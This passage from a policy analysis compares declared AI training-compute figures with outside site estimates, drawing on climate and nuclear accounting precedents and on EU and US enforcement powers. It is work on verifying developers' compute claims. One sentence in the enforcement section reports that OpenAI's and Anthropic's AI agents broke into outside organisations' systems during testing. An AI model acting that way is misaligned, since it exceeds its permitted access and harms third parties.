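| Sold capacity | 5 | 5 |
| Unexplained | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Site estimate** | **47** | **47** |

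Sorting compute into categories doesn't change the total, just as with land use. Reinforcement learning will probably be the hardest to classify, much as shifting cultivation is for forests. Denain and Wu describe it as heavy on inference, because the model has to produce many attempts before anyone can reward the good ones. A ledger organised by type of job could record the attempts as inference and the model updates as training.

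### Two counting rules, two residuals

The analyst now takes out of the site estimate whatever the counting rule excludes. A narrow rule would count only the main run. The EU's cumulative rule also counts later training and any synthetic data that the developer keeps private. In units of 10^25 FLOP:

main run only: 47 − (2.5 + 1 + 3 + 6 + 20 + 1 + 5) = 8.5

EU rule: 47 − (3 + 6 + 20 + 1 + 5) = 12

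| Comparison | Outside estimate | Declared | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before translation | 47 | 8 | 39 |
| Main run only | 8.5 | 8 | 0.5 |
| EU rule | 12 | 8 | 4 |

The EU rule removes about 90% of the original gap and the narrow rule about 99%, but the two rules lead to different verdicts. On the narrow count, the declaration is within 6% of the estimate. On the EU count, it is a third below the estimate, which is outside the 30% margin. California's law includes later training but doesn't mention synthetic data, so its count could be 11. That would put the model above the 10^26 threshold, although the declared figure is below it.

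An analyst who didn't know which rule the developer used could therefore take the same ledger and site estimate and report either a good match or a serious understatement.

### What a 30% error does to the result

So far the site estimate has been treated as exact. Epoch AI's estimates of a site's power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so 30% is a fair allowance for error in the number of chips:

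0.3 × 4.7 × 10^26 ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP

This is larger than the 10^26 threshold and 1.75 times the declared run. If the analyst subtracts the other items as fixed amounts, the remainder keeps the whole error. The EU figure becomes 12 ± 14, so training the model could have taken anywhere from zero to 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

Errors in the other items matter less. The inference entry could be wrong by about 7, which is roughly the difference between giving inference half and a third of the compute left after sales and non-AI work. If that error is independent of the first, the two combine as follows:

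√(14² + 7²) ≈ 16

Better records of inference would barely help while the site estimate is this uncertain.

The analyst can get a much narrower range by using the ledger for shares instead of amounts. Under the EU rule, the declared model used about 26% of the site's compute, and 30% of 12 is only 3.6. But the range is narrower because the analyst has trusted shares supplied by the developer, whose declaration is being checked. A false ledger would produce an equally narrow range around the wrong number.

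Even 30% is optimistic, because it leaves out utilisation. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for main training runs on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections. At those rates the invented site would have performed 1.7 to 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Inference usually achieves lower utilisation than training, so applying a single rate to the whole site will tend to overstate the total. It would be safer to balance the account in chip-hours (324 million in this case) and convert only the model's share into FLOP, using its own utilisation rate.

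An analyst can also overestimate compute by using the speed for the wrong number format. Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents by their 8-bit speed, about twice the 16-bit speed assumed above. An analyst who used the 8-bit speed for 150,000 H100-equivalents from its database would get 9.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is far too high if the developer trained at 16 bits.

The outside estimate is more useful for checking the ledger as a whole. With a 30% error, it implies that the chips performed between 3.3 and 6.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If a developer's entries added up to only 2 × 10^26, the developer would need to explain the gap. But if the developer left a single run of 10^26 off an otherwise accurate ledger, the remaining entries would add up to about 3.7 × 10^26, which is within the range. The check can therefore expose a gross misstatement, but it can't confirm the figure for one run.

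### The same comparison with a meter inside

If inspectors measured the site's compute from inside and got the same central result with an error of 10%, the error would fall to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and the plausible range for the site would narrow to between 4.2 and 5.2 × 10^26 FLOP. That is more accurate than most of the power-based estimates from the workstation experiment, and nobody has shown that it is possible at this scale.

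The ledger that omits the 10^26 FLOP run would now fail. A developer could still leave out about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for four runs at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

The meter doesn't settle the dispute over the declared model either, because the error of 4.7 is larger than the residual of 4 under the EU rule. Inspectors could reduce the error by metering only the chips that trained this model. A 10% error on 12 is 1.2, which would place the model above 10^26 and make the shortfall in the declaration clear. But inspectors would have to know which chips those were, and that the chips had done nothing else.

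No meter of total compute, however accurate, would reveal a hidden run that the developer had entered as inference. The total would be right and only the label false. One way to test the label is to count the text that the models processed for customers. According to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, a token costs about a third as much in inference as in training, or roughly two operations per parameter. If all the inference came from a dense model with 400 billion parameters, the 2 × 10^26 FLOP in the ledger would correspond to:

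2 × 10^26 ÷ (2 × 4 × 10^11) = 2.5 × 10^14 tokens

That is 250 trillion tokens. If billing records showed half as many, 10^26 FLOP would be unexplained, which is enough for a training run that reaches the threshold. Outsiders can't make this comparison today, even for a company about to sell shares to the public. Strauss and O'Reilly found that Anthropic's filing gives neither the number of tokens its models processed nor the share of its contracted computing capacity that is in use.

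### Explaining the residual

For countries, a residual could come from an error in the inventory, the model or the translation. The same three kinds of error could explain the 4 × 10^25 FLOP that remain under the EU rule.

The declaration is the most likely culprit here, because later training and synthetic data account for 3.5 of the 4. The analyst can test this if the model's size and training data are known. With 400 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens, the model formula gives:

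6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP

This is almost exactly the declared figure, so the developer seems to have declared only the main run. It may have misread the rule or hoped nobody would notice. The description of its method, which must accompany an EU notification, would help distinguish the two. If the description openly covers only the main run, that suggests a mistake, but if it claims to include later training, it is false.

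An error in the site estimate could also explain the whole residual. If real utilisation averaged 36.6% instead of 40%, the total would fall by 4 × 10^25 FLOP. No outside analyst knows utilisation that precisely, so without the ledger there would be no reason to suspect the developer. The close match under the narrow rule is weak evidence too, because a residual of 0.5 with an error of 14 is mostly luck.

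Errors in translation could make the EU figure of 12 too high or too low. If the older model's text also helped train other models, the analyst has attributed too much of the compute behind that text to this one, and the figure is too high. If the inference entry still contains attempts from reinforcement learning, the figure is too low and the declaration is further off than it looks. The analyst would have to ask the developer how it labelled these jobs, just as researchers comparing land-use figures would have to ask Nigeria's compilers.

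### A plausibility test for declared compute

Dividing a country's forest sink by its forest area exposed Malaysia's implausible growth without any independent estimate of the sink. A similar test for compute would divide the declared FLOP by the most that the chips could have performed:

implied utilisation = declared FLOP ÷ (chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s)

If the developer says its main run took 40,000 chips and 58 days, the result is 40%, which is unremarkable. Anything above 100% is impossible. For ordinary training, an analyst might start by questioning results outside 15–60%, since Denain and Wu's range begins at 15% and the European Commission assumed 50% for one H100 run. Reinforcement learning would need a lower range, but the evidence for one is poor. The main text of Denain and Wu's article gives 5–20%, while its appendix gives 1–10%.

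Another test is whether the declared figure is too small for the model. A figure well below 6 × P × D can't be right, as long as P counts only the parameters in use.

| Misleading declaration | Test against the chips | Test against size and data |
|---|---|---|
| More FLOP than the chips could perform | Catches it | Misses it |
| Half the main run, with true size and data | Usually misses it | Catches it |
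| Half the main run, with the token count halved too | Usually misses it | Misses it |
| Later training left out | Misses it | Misses it |
| Another large model not declared | Misses it | Misses it |

The test against chip-hours is weak at detecting understatement because honest utilisation varies widely. A developer whose run achieved 40% utilisation could declare half the true compute and still appear to have achieved 20%, about the average across Nvidia's own clusters. It would have to understate by a factor of more than 2.7 to fall below 15%. The test also needs chip-hours from someone else, such as a cloud operator, because a developer reporting its own could halve them along with the FLOP. Mali passed the forest test in a similar way, by reporting a larger forest.

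Catching exaggeration matters because a developer could hide one run by overstating the compute used by another, so that the site's account still balanced. It could get a similar effect by falsely claiming that a legitimate job had run slowly. To rule that out, verifiers would need to know the best utilisation that a given job could achieve on given hardware, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

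Past trends are a poor test of a declared compute figure. OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation of GPT, as Epoch AI notes, and then trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. An analyst who expected another hundredfold increase would have judged an accurate declaration for GPT-5 far too low.

### Who decides what counts as one run

Every comparison above depends on the developer's labels, and changing a label can move a model across a threshold without changing any work on the chips. Suppose the developer corrects its declaration to follow the EU rule. It adds later training and synthetic data to the main run and declares 11.5 × 10^25 FLOP, against a translated estimate of 12. It then decides that its reinforcement learning was really a series of experiments, which the rule leaves out. In units of 10^25 FLOP:

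| | Declared | Translated estimate | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning counted as training | 11.5 | 12 | 0.5 |
| Reinforcement learning counted as experiments | 9 | 9.5 | 0.5 |

The declared figure and the independent estimate match equally well both times, but the model's compute figure has gone from above 10^26 to below it. The same thing happened with the invented country that declared more of its forest managed.

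The boundary between an experiment and a final run matters so much because most R&D compute goes to experiments and other research. At OpenAI in 2024, final runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending, so reclassifying a tenth of the remainder as final runs would nearly double their share. Epoch AI's estimate leaves out "derisking runs", in which a team rehearses a large run to find problems early. This is sensible if the team discards the rehearsed model, but if it continues training from that model's weights, the rehearsal was the first part of the final run.

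Developers can also divide the work between models. A hypothetical developer could use 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train a large internal model, then 8 × 10^25 to train a public model on its answers. The EU rule counts the compute used to generate the answers, if they aren't public, but not the compute used to train the larger model. The public model's figure would therefore be correct but omit about 65% of the total. Whether the internal model needed its own notification would depend on whether the Commission considered it essential to a product.

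A rule based on weights would remove some of this freedom. A run would include any training whose results survive in the released model's weights, whatever the developer called it. The relabelled reinforcement learning and the rehearsal would then count again, and inspectors could check this by following the chain of saved weights. The larger internal model's training would still not count, because the public model learned from that model's answers but uses none of its weights.

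A partial remedy for that case is to copy the land-use guidelines' advice to track unmanaged land too. A developer could report how much compute it had classified as experiments, other training and inference, even where the rule excludes those categories. The 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP would then appear under other training, and a regulator could ask what the model was for.

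## Who could check developers' figures, and with what powers

A regulator who saw 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP listed under "other training" could demand an explanation only if a law required the developer to give one. The European Union has such a law, the AI Act, which its AI Office has had the power to enforce against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). No American regulator seems to have a comparable power over compute figures.

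### What the AI Office can demand

The table lists the Commission's main powers. The last column is an inference, because none of the articles was written with compute checks in mind.

| Article | What the Commission may do | What it could add to a compute check |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request the technical documentation and further information | Chip-hours, utilisation logs and the counting method |
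| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access to it | The exact number of parameters, and possibly saved training records |
| 93 | Require changes, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Nothing directly |
| 101 | Impose fines | A reason to give true and complete figures |

The first power, under Article 91, is the most useful here. It lets the European Commission request any additional information it needs to assess whether a developer complies with the Act, which should include the logs behind a declared total. It applies to every developer of a general-purpose model on the EU market, so a company that declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold for the stricter duties, would still have to answer a request.

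But Article 91 is addressed to developers and doesn't mention cloud operators. The AI Office could ask OpenAI how many chip-hours it used at Abilene, but apparently couldn't use this article to ask Oracle, whose records would be a more independent check.

The European Commission's *Article 92* also lets the AI Office evaluate a model, either to check compliance when the documents it has requested are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that this may involve access to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. With the weights, an evaluator could count the parameters and so check P in the model formula. The number of training tokens would still have to come from the developer's records.

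The regulation doesn't mention training clusters, and "hosting" normally means running the finished model, which may happen on different chips from those used in training. The list of access types is open-ended and can extend to everything the developer's employees may see, so the Commission could argue that the list covers training logs and saved checkpoints. A power meter in a training hall would be harder to justify, because the access has to be suitable for evaluating a model.

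The Commission can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission can impose a fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, or for refusing access to a model. It has to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, so it could fine a developer who had carelessly left out some logs without proving concealment.

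### The first four months

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical dialogues with developers the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't sufficient. This resembles the facilitative approach to climate reports, except that the AI Office can also impose fines.

The first formal requests, in August 2026, concerned security, outside evaluators' access to models and the monitoring of how people use them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. Compute wasn't among the reported topics, but it may still have come up. Mätzler writes that the requests showed the office expected developers to have checked the criteria for systemic risk, which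 include the compute threshold.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems. Both companies had voluntarily supplied documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers the incidents because they happened during testing.

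That dispute also matters for compute, because if the lawyers are right, the AI Office may be unable to demand records of a model that a developer uses only for research. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying in September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

The EU AI Office is short of staff. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A compute audit would compete for staff time with work on cyberattacks and loss of control, which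 most of the staff would probably consider more urgent.

The office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whose fields include compute measurement, according to the European Commission. The panel can ask the Commission to request information from a developer if it gives good reasons. If an outside analyst estimated a model's training compute at three times the declared figure, a panel member could raise the discrepancy, and the developer might then have to explain it. Employees who know that a figure is false can report it through the AI Office's whistleblower tool.

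### American powers and proposals

California's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish the documents required by the state's frontier AI law. None of those documents contains a compute figure. The attorney general could presumably seek training records to investigate whether a developer had wrongly treated its model as below 10^26 operations, but would first need some reason to suspect this. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, doesn't require a compute figure either.

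At the federal level, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the arrangement works like licensing in practice. As of early November, according to The Information, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether officials ask developers about compute. Testing a finished model wouldn't reliably reveal how much compute was used to train it.

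*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three broader proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and provide for evaluations of advanced models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Both bills focus on the model rather than the training records.

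The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the most relevant because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Hungary has proposed something similar for the EU, as Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*. An evaluator who worked there every day could learn which computing jobs the staff really regard as experiments, if the law let them see training records. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the computing power of the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow about sixfold in that time.

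### Incentives, secrecy and speed

A country may want to report a large forest sink to look close to carbon neutral, but also to report high past emissions to earn payments for protecting its forests. The two figures have to be consistent, which limits how much it can exaggerate either one.

A developer benefits from declaring a low figure if that keeps a model below a threshold, and from publishing nothing if competitors might learn from the details. Baker and colleagues argue that competition pushes even well-meaning companies to neglect risks to national security and other harms to outsiders. Developers also have reasons to exaggerate, mostly to investors, but they usually exaggerate the size of a site. A company can truthfully announce a gigawatt campus and declare a small training run, so the two statements don't constrain each other the way a country's two forest figures do.

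Secrecy is a greater obstacle to checking compute than to checking land use. Anyone can obtain satellite images of a forest, whereas a developer's training logs are trade secrets. The implementing regulation generally bars the Commission from disclosing business secrets it obtains for fining proceedings. The public might therefore learn that the Commission had fined a developer over its compute figure without learning how far off the figure was.

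Publishing a training compute total would give away less than developers may fear. A figure of 8 × 10^25 FLOP fits a dense model with 400 billion parameters trained on about 33 trillion tokens, but it also fits one with 200 billion parameters and 67 trillion tokens. A competitor would need one of those numbers to work out the other. A checker needs chip-hours, token counts and the breakdown between research and training, which would give away much more. There is therefore a good case for publishing totals, but a weaker one for publishing this evidence.

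The number of reporters also affects how well outsiders can check the figures. The climate treaty has about 195 parties, which gives analysts a wide range of forests to compare, and the threshold for an implausible sink came partly from that range. Few companies train models above 10^25 FLOP. Each could get more attention than a country does, but outsiders have too few declared runs to judge what utilisation is normal. The AI Office can ask all of these companies for information, so it could privately learn what is normal.

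The long delays in climate review do limited damage to the evidence, because the forest is usually still there and satellite archives go back decades. A training run leaves only the model and whatever records the developer kept. Under the implementing regulation, a developer facing a fine has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, enough time for Colossus 2 to complete about eight training runs of 10^26 FLOP.

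A regulator could hardly work at that speed, but it may not need to if it is only checking a total. If developers had to keep tamper-evident logs of every large run, an inspector could check them months later. Speed matters more when the aim is to stop a dangerous model before release. The Commission can order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It needs an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage to do so, and a wrong compute figure alone would rarely be enough.

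### How nuclear inspectors check an account

Nuclear safeguards offer a different precedent, because the evidence there is also sensitive. Governments declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and its inspectors visit the sites to test the accounts. For each site and period, they calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

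Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg, ships out 100 kg and has 517 kg at the end. That leaves 3 kg unaccounted for. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough to make a bomb, so inspectors would compare the missing amount with both that figure and the measurement error.

A site's compute account has the same form and the same weakness as a nuclear plant's plutonium account. A plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a 1% measurement error could lose 80 kg without the accounts revealing it. That is ten times the 8 kg that the IAEA defines as a significant quantity. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals to detect whether anyone has moved material between counts. Scher and Thiergart propose similar measures for AI chips.

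The analogy with nuclear material accounting fits the chips better than the FLOP they perform. Inspectors may later find plutonium that was left out of an account, because it still exists, but they can't go back and count an hour of computing. They can establish today that all 150,000 chips are in the building, but they need a continuous record to know what the chips did last month.

Nuclear inspectors have also had to learn that an accurate declaration can be incomplete. Before 1991, they checked the material Iraq declared while the country worked on enriching uranium at undeclared sites. The IAEA then developed an additional agreement that gives inspectors broader information and access to more places in the countries that accept it. An AI regulator that audited only declared training runs could similarly miss undeclared ones.

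Another lesson Baker and colleagues take from this field is that others can treat a party's refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, or the rules can make refusal itself a violation. The AI Act already takes the second approach by allowing fines for refusing access. Climate review has no equivalent, since a government can withhold the data behind its forest sink and face only a recommendation.

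### Data centres abroad

An analyst can study Brazil's forests from anywhere, but an inspector needs a legal right to enter a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia. The EU's powers apply to a company because it offers its model in Europe, wherever it trained the model. The Commission can threaten the company with fines or exclusion from the market, which may persuade it to hand over logs. But European officials still can't enter an American or Chinese building without local permission, and the threat has little force against a company that doesn't sell in Europe.

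Governments can also reach sites abroad through the companies that operate them. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, examined 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth about $360 billion. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, their share of the value was 56%. Projects operated by Chinese companies accounted for 5% of the total value, which is probably an underestimate because information on them is scarce.

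International law recognises a state's claim to regulate its own companies abroad as well as activity on its territory. Richardson and colleagues cite an estimate that the United States hosts 54% of the world's computing capacity. If American companies also operated 48% of the rest, the US government would have some legal hold over:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 76% of world capacity

This is only a rough guide, because it treats investment as a measure of compute and the project data end in 2024. Richardson and colleagues couldn't identify an operator for 36% of the value, so the American share could be higher. Many of the projects are ordinary data centres that could never train a frontier model.

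An American rule requiring operators to keep records of their customers' chip use could provide a second account of many training runs in dozens of countries without inspections abroad. But the host country may have its own legal claim over the same data centre, and Richardson and colleagues stress that a legal claim doesn't guarantee control. A government that built data centres to gain independence from foreign powers might well forbid an operator to share its logs with the US government. The rule would also be of little help with sites that Chinese companies operate in China, such as Horinger.

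### Open comparison or inspection

Open comparison has worked well for land use, where researchers could explain most of the gap between national figures and independent estimates without access to any forest ministry. The same openness would help with compute when the dispute is about what to count. If a developer published its total and its counting rule, an analyst could see whether it had left out later training.

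The main objection to relying on publication alone is that the error in an outside estimate of a large site's compute can be larger than the compute declared for the training run, so analysts would still disagree about how much of the site's capacity was used. A law could require developers to publish their total compute, but a developer willing to give the regulator a false figure could publish the same one.

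Inspectors with legal access could test the logs and labels that outsiders have to take on trust. Scher and Thiergart say that physical access can often replace verification technology that doesn't exist yet, such as tamper-proof chips. In its comments on the draft EU rules, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group on AI risk, supported broad access to model weights and hosting infrastructure, which it considers necessary for rigorous evaluations.

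Companies worry about what inspectors might expose. CCIA Europe (2026), a technology trade association, asked for the same rules to better protect model security and companies' rights of defence. The concern is reasonable, because the final regulation lets the Commission make a developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. This keeps the developer from learning what they tested, but could also make a leak harder to trace. Baker and colleagues warn more generally that verification could expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They suggest limiting it to uses of thousands of chips over months and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

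If inspections are confidential, the public also has to trust the inspector. Outsiders could still challenge Malaysia's figure for its forest sink after a UN review had left it unchanged. If the AI Office accepted a false compute figure, nobody else would have the numbers to challenge it.

The two approaches can be combined by publishing the result and keeping the evidence private. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of the choices behind developers' safety claims, which would make those choices visible without dictating them. For compute, a developer could state whether its total includes synthetic data, reinforcement learning and rehearsal runs. The AI Office could check the training logs in private, then publish the declared total, the counting choices and the size of any unexplained difference. Outside analysts could compare the published total with their own estimates without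 seeing the logs. Because the Act doesn't require developers to publish their totals, the AI Office would probably need their consent or a change in the law to do so.
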